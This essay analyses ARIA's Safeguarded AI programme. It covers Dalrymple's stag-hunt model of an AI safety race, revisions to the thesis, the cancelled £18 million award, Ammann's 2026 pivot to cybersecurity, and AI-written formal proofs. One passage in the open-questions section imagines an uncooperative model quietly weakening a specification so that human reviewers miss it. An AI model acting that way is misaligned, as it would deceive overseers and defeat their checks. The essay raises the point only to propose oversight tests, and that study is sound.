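Dalrymple's largest bet was political. He hoped a successful programme would convince the leading AI developers, whether companies or states, to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until it was safe to do more. In Appendix B, he modelled this choice as a game between two players who each choose "safe" or "mainstream" AI.

The payoffs run from 0 to 1. An accident gives both players 0. If there is no accident, a player who wins the race with mainstream AI gets 1 and the loser gets 0.1. Dalrymple put the chance of an accident at 50% for mainstream AI and 0.6% for safe AI. If both players choose the same kind of AI, each has an even chance of winning, but a player with safe AI facing a mainstream rival wins only 5% of the time.

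Choosing safe AI costs money while the restrictions last. In Dalrymple's worked example, they last 10 years. During that time safe AI yields 16.9% of the value of mainstream AI, and afterwards players can collect the full value. He discounts future income at 5.33% a year, the US central bank's interest rate at the time, so income after the tenth year makes up 59.5% of the total present value. The value of safe AI is therefore 0.595 + 0.169 × 0.405, or about 0.66.

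The four payoffs follow from these numbers:

- **Both safe.** Each player gets almost the full 0.66, because the loser keeps 99% of what the winner gets and accidents are rare.
- **Mainstream against safe.** The mainstream player wins 95% of the time and then has a 50% chance of getting 1, which is worth 0.475. The other 5% of cases add about 0.03, for a total of 0.51.
- **Safe against mainstream.** The safe player usually loses and has a 50% chance of keeping 0.1. With the rare wins, this comes to 0.08.
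- **Both mainstream.** Each player has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.1, halved by the accident risk, which gives 0.28.

| | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player can improve on by changing alone. Both playing safe is one, because a player who switched would drop from 0.66 to 0.51. Both playing mainstream is another, because a player who switched would drop from 0.28 to 0.08. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but cooperating makes sense only for a player who trusts the other to do the same. With these payoffs, a player should choose safe only if they are at least 57% sure that the other will.

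The good outcome depends heavily on the 50% accident risk. Dalrymple chose that figure as the "minimally confident" one, so it reflects ignorance rather than evidence. If the risk is *p*, with everything else fixed, the payoff from choosing mainstream against a safe player is 0.95 × (1 − *p*) + 0.033. This equals the 0.656 from mutual safety when *p* is about 34.4%. Below that, each player does better by defecting, so mutual safety is no longer an equilibrium. At a risk of 20%, for example, defecting yields 0.79. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would prefer mutual safety but each has an incentive to defect from it.

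The claim that a successful programme would make cooperation stable is therefore false if the accident risk is below about 34%. This threshold follows from Dalrymple's numbers, though he does not state it. He does plot how the game changes with accident risk, and the plot shows a prisoner's dilemma at low risk, but it uses a discount rate of 1%. Players that patient lose little by waiting, so the threshold falls to about 9%.

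No one can measure the probability of an accident that would happen only once, but players act on their beliefs about the risk. ARIA could ask senior people in governments and AI companies to estimate the accident risk of mainstream AI. If most estimates were well below 34%, the model would predict a race even after a perfect demonstration of safe AI. With mainstream risk at 50%, mutual safety would remain an equilibrium even if safe AI had an accident risk of 24%, so in this model the quality of the guarantee matters much less than how risky players believe mainstream AI to be.

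Dalrymple stated that cooperation requires the restrictions to last less than 15 years and safe AI to yield more than 5% of mainstream AI's value in the meantime. Values just inside both limits can still favour defecting. At exactly 15 years and 5%, mutual safety is worth 0.48 and defecting is worth 0.50. A yield of 5% is enough only if the delay is under about 14.2 years, and a 15-year delay requires a yield of about 8.6%.

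The margin would also be thin if the programme succeeded. An accessible version of the thesis gives Dalrymple's figures for three scenarios. He suggests that people currently expect safe AI to take 30 years and yield 3%, which makes mutual safety worse for both players than a race. After a successful programme, they would expect 13 years and 6%, although the reality would be close to the 10-year case above. Under those expectations, mutual safety beats defection by only 0.53 to 0.50, and it stops being an equilibrium once the accident risk falls below about 47%. Players decide based on expectations, so this threshold is arguably the more relevant one, and it is only about three percentage points below the assumed 50%.

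The game deliberately leaves out inspections and penalties, which could make defection less attractive. Dalrymple wanted rival countries to be able to check each other's certificates, which is a possible remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. But if cooperation depends on enforcement, a technical demonstration alone would not bring it about.

### Open questions and revisions in 2024

None of these doubts appears under "What we are still trying to figure out". Dalrymple lists three questions there: how each part of the programme could start quickly, how teams should agree on requirements and interfaces, and whether TA2 would attract strong enough people to the UK. These concern logistics and recruitment, so answering them would not show whether a gatekeeper works.

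He put scientific uncertainties in Appendix A, as research problems for the theory teams. One is whether researchers can build a proof system that establishes bounds on probabilities in systems that mix continuous physics with sudden changes. A firm no would have badly damaged the central bet, but the appendix does not link any answer to a decision about the programme.

Dalrymple published the thesis in February 2024 and changed the plan in response to public feedback. Commenters had worried about whether the tools would suit real uses, so in version 1.1 he moved the first funding call for applications from last place to second, right after theory. The new order let future users set requirements before engineers built much. This was a sensible response to the adoption problem, though it did not add a test of adoption.

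A revision in August 2024 went further by weakening the standard of proof. Dalrymple had originally wanted proofs of a definite limit on risk. He now wrote that the feasibility of such proofs was "uncertain" and also accepted methods whose estimates are guaranteed to become correct only as computing time grows without limit, provided the methods included adversarial training. Such an estimate can be badly wrong when an operator has to rely on it. The change made success in TA2 easier to achieve and less meaningful. The subtitle also changed, from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "Constructing safety by design". Dalrymple explained the technical change in the note on how his thinking had evolved, but the document still had "v1.1" on its first page, so two theses with different standards of proof carry the same version number.

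## What changed the programme's course in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, ARIA opened a competition for £18 million, almost a third of the Safeguarded AI budget, to run the programme's machine-learning work. It cancelled the competition that autumn because general-purpose AI models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. By May 2026 he had handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who published a new thesis with different priorities.

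### Cancelling the £18 million award

The winner would have run the whole of the 2024 TA2 from early 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA wanted a new UK non-profit with strict security, and ruled out companies and universities as direct hosts. Applicants could write up to 50 pages, including up to 40 on how they would organise and govern the new body. They also had to arrange at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to develop bids.

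In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had also exceeded expectations. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Dalrymple said he was responding to a trend across four or five models rather than to a single release.

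Judging by his account, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer around the 1 October application deadline that they would probably choose nobody. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable than when the programme began. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not thought this possible so late, but he quickly agreed. They then called Ilan Gur, who was still chief executive, and he agreed too. ARIA published the interview on 28 November.

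ARIA stopped before it had committed the £18 million, but the applicants had already done much of their work. Dalrymple's evidence was thin. He gave no figures for how well he had expected the models to do, so readers can't tell how far they exceeded his expectations. METR's tests mostly cover software work, so they are only indirect evidence of whether AI can model a power grid or prove that a controller is safe.

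### The premise that failed

In 2024, Dalrymple planned to further train AI companies' general-purpose models for specialised jobs: building mathematical models of the world, searching for proofs, and producing controllers that are easy to verify. Paying for a dedicated team made sense only if general-purpose models would not learn these jobs soon enough without one. He did not state this premise in the thesis, even among his open questions.

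The premise has clearly failed for proof. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a formal methods specialist was surprised to find that Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, was good at theorem proving, although it still needed an expert as "project manager". Other projects have needed much less human work. In *lf-lean*, the verification company Theorem describes how AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language to another, and verified the translation, with about two days of human effort. Theorem estimates that one person would have needed 2.75 years to do this by hand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in September 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year project to produce such a proof.

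With hindsight, it was a mistake to expect general models to lack skill at writing proofs. A proof checker is fast and reliable, so AI companies can use it to train their models. The computer scientist Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects anything they make up. Dalrymple's gatekeeper relied on the same kind of checking, so he had some reason to expect that companies would use it too.

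There is much less evidence on the other jobs. None of these results involved modelling an electricity grid or training a controller to run one. By cancelling the award, ARIA also lost its planned test of whether a certified controller could outperform uncertified ones. Ammann still aims to develop certified controllers later but doesn't require them to outperform uncertified ones.

### The 2026 thesis

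Ammann had worked on Safeguarded AI since before it began, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. ARIA said the contracts and objectives of the teams building tools would not change. This continuity probably helped those teams, but it also meant nobody from outside reassessed the programme's beliefs.

In her thesis, Ammann redirected the £18 million towards building an open-source toolkit that "fleets of AI agents" can use to produce software, designs and scientific models together with proofs about them. She argues that AI now writes software much faster than anyone can check it. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken an engineer two to 17 weeks.

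ARIA's programme now puts cybersecurity first because, according to Ammann, AI is making cyberattacks easier and DARPA has already shown what verified software can do. In DARPA's HACMS programme, which Fisher led, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Dalrymple had added in the November interview that feedback comes much faster in information technology, which matters if AI will change society sooner than he had thought. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for physical applications such as power grids, though existing projects continued to their scheduled end.

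The political goal changed most. In a later version of the first thesis, ARIA had proposed joint workshops, working groups and shared funding with other countries. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. She refers readers to the November interview about the changes, but Dalrymple does not mention international agreement there.

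| Premise in 2024 | Position by May 2026 | Evidence ARIA gave |
|---|---|---|
| General models need a dedicated team to adapt them for proof and modelling | Dropped | Several models beat Dalrymple's expectations, as did METR's measurements |
| Experts can write usable models and safety specifications with AI help | Kept, with more money for tools | Faster AI progress as a reason to expand the tools, but no test of the premise |
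| Physical systems such as power grids are the best place to start | Replaced by cybersecurity | Faster AI progress, the growing cyber threat and DARPA's results |
| Dangerous AI might not become openly available | Dropped | Faster AI progress |
| A successful demonstration could bring about international agreement on gatekeepers | Replaced by societal resilience | A judgement that timely agreement is less likely |

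ARIA explained the move to cybersecurity by writing that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do serious harm as well as good. The admission was important because a gatekeeper protects people much less if attackers can get the same AI without one. But the hypothesis was not among the open questions in 2024, and fast progress alone could not falsify it. Developers would also have to release the dangerous systems, and ARIA did not say which releases it had in mind.

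### Learning or moving the target

This is arguably the kind of learning a published thesis is supposed to allow. Dalrymple made a specific bet, saw evidence against it, and dropped it before ARIA spent the money. He explained the decision in public, including that a colleague had suggested stopping. In Gur's view, a failed bet is only weak evidence against the direction behind it, so ARIA had no reason to abandon the area. Events since have supported the decision. In 2026, Claude was already writing millions of lines of proofs, while a new organisation would have spent the year hiring staff and training models to find them.

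A critic could reply that an agency can reconcile any result with its thesis in this way. In November 2025, ARIA said its conviction in the vision "remains unchanged", but six months later Ammann introduced her document as an account of "the new programme vision". Dalrymple had hoped to change how the leading developers use superhuman AI, whereas Ammann wants to help people build trustworthy software and infrastructure. No one had said beforehand what rate of AI progress would make the machine-learning team unnecessary. ARIA could have cited the same new models as a reason to continue, since a team that starts with better models can achieve more.

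ARIA had come close to stating what evidence would count against the programme. In its June 2025 call, it asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do and to predict how their own results would improve over two years, allowing for general AI progress. ARIA could have used the answers to estimate how much a dedicated team would add. It could also have made this a test the programme could fail, by announcing a minimum improvement and promising to make no award if every bid fell short.

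The £18 million decision is better described as learning, because Dalrymple gave a reason for it that later results have largely supported. The critic is more persuasive about the political goal, because international agreement was the programme's largest bet and ARIA replaced it without publishing evidence. Ammann also left the game-theory model out of her thesis, so readers can't tell whether she thinks its assumptions were wrong or just that governments and companies aren't behaving as Dalrymple had hoped.

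### Which open questions could become falsifiers

Ammann describes the programme as "a set of bets about a moving target" and lists several open questions. These questions are more useful than those from 2024, which were about logistics and recruitment, but she does not say which answers would make ARIA give up a bet.

The most important question is whether developers' methods for controlling AI will keep working as it improves, and whether ARIA should assume that leading models "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". A proof checker will catch a false proof from an uncooperative model, but not a specification that the model has quietly weakened. Ammann hopes a small human team can supervise a much larger fleet of agents, which would be unsafe if reviewers often missed such changes.

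ARIA could test this by hiding flaws in specifications and counting how many reviewers find. If reviewers missed more than an agreed share in 2027, that would count against the bet. The question is hard to use as written because "reasonably" is undefined and the programme ends three years before 2030.

Ammann also asks how quickly AI-enabled verification will spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering, and whether ARIA should open another call for applications in 2027. It helps that the question is tied to a decision, but ARIA could use either answer to justify more spending, because fast progress could be seen as an opportunity and slow progress as a sign that the field needs more money. Ammann could turn the question into a test that the thesis could fail by naming a physical system that a team should have verified by mid-2027 and committing to cancel the call if none has.

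She also asks how to maintain the tools and get verified products into use after the programme. ARIA could measure this by counting the outside projects that still rely on the toolkit in, say, 2029. She asks, too, what new challenges success would bring, but no answer to that could count against the thesis because the question assumes success.

The cybersecurity call contains a better candidate, a test of whether AI can make formal verification a practical defence against cyberattacks across many systems. Teams have to prove key security properties of their software under a stated threat model, a description of what an attacker can do. A separate red team then attacks the software. If an attack within the threat model broke a property the team had proved, the proof must have relied on a faulty model or specification. If attackers kept succeeding by methods outside the threat model, the proofs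 would be sound but of little practical use. This is the right experiment, but ARIA would need to say how many failures, or what cost per component, would show that the method is impractical.

### Verification without ARIA

Both theses open with ARIA's condition that a programme should seek a capability "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". It was already doubtful that AI-written proofs about software met this condition when Ammann's thesis came out. A month earlier, *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) had described a GitHub project that automates the whole process, from studying the code to writing specifications and proving theorems. With almost no human involvement, the project produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real codebases and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

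A much larger result followed in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

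The libraries came from a Google project that uses fuzz testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries, whereas a proof can cover all inputs up to a stated limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 test programs would finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes, assuming that a mathematical model of the processor and operating system is accurate.

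So Ammann was right that AI could greatly increase the scale of verification, but the same result weakens the case for ARIA paying to demonstrate it. ARIA's best defence is that the proofs cover only a narrow property, that a library runs without crashing. Such a library can still return a wrong answer or accept a forged signature. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for critical infrastructure. This would require much more work on the specification, because a firewall needs its own definition of which traffic to let through, whereas much the same no-crash specification works for every library.

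People in the field increasingly see specification as the hard part of formal verification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification, model and assumptions becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells this expertise, so they have an interest in making that argument. But Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about AI-written proofs and still warns that formally verified systems can have bugs. These arguments support ARIA's spending on modelling and on tools that help people review specifications.

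The case for new proof infrastructure is weaker. Ammann argues that existing proof software was designed for humans and that ARIA needs to redesign it for many AI agents working in parallel. Yet according to Keles, Claude verified the libraries in Rocq, an existing proof language. Claude also proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, another existing language. ARIA's replacement could still be faster or cheaper, which ARIA could test by having the same AI agents verify the same software with each system. If the new system had no clear advantage, ARIA should give up that bet.

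ARIA probably has most to add on systems that combine software with physics and chance, such as power grids and medical devices. The published work on these systems is at an early stage. A team led by the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. In April 2026, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead theory projects in the programme, published a paper on combining stability proofs for separate components into a proof for the whole system.

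The cybersecurity evidence is also still to come. The first call closed on 1 July, and by December ARIA had not announced the winners. It is now accepting further bids on a rolling basis from teams that will work in eight-week sprints.

The June 2025 call gave outsiders dates for checking progress on the tools. The theory teams were to hand over a full definition of the programme's modelling and proof language in September 2026, and the software teams to finish implementing it by September 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* still describes the definition as an "intended output". Even if the teams meet both dates, the software would be ready only about three months before the programme ends, leaving little time to try it on a real power grid or medical device.
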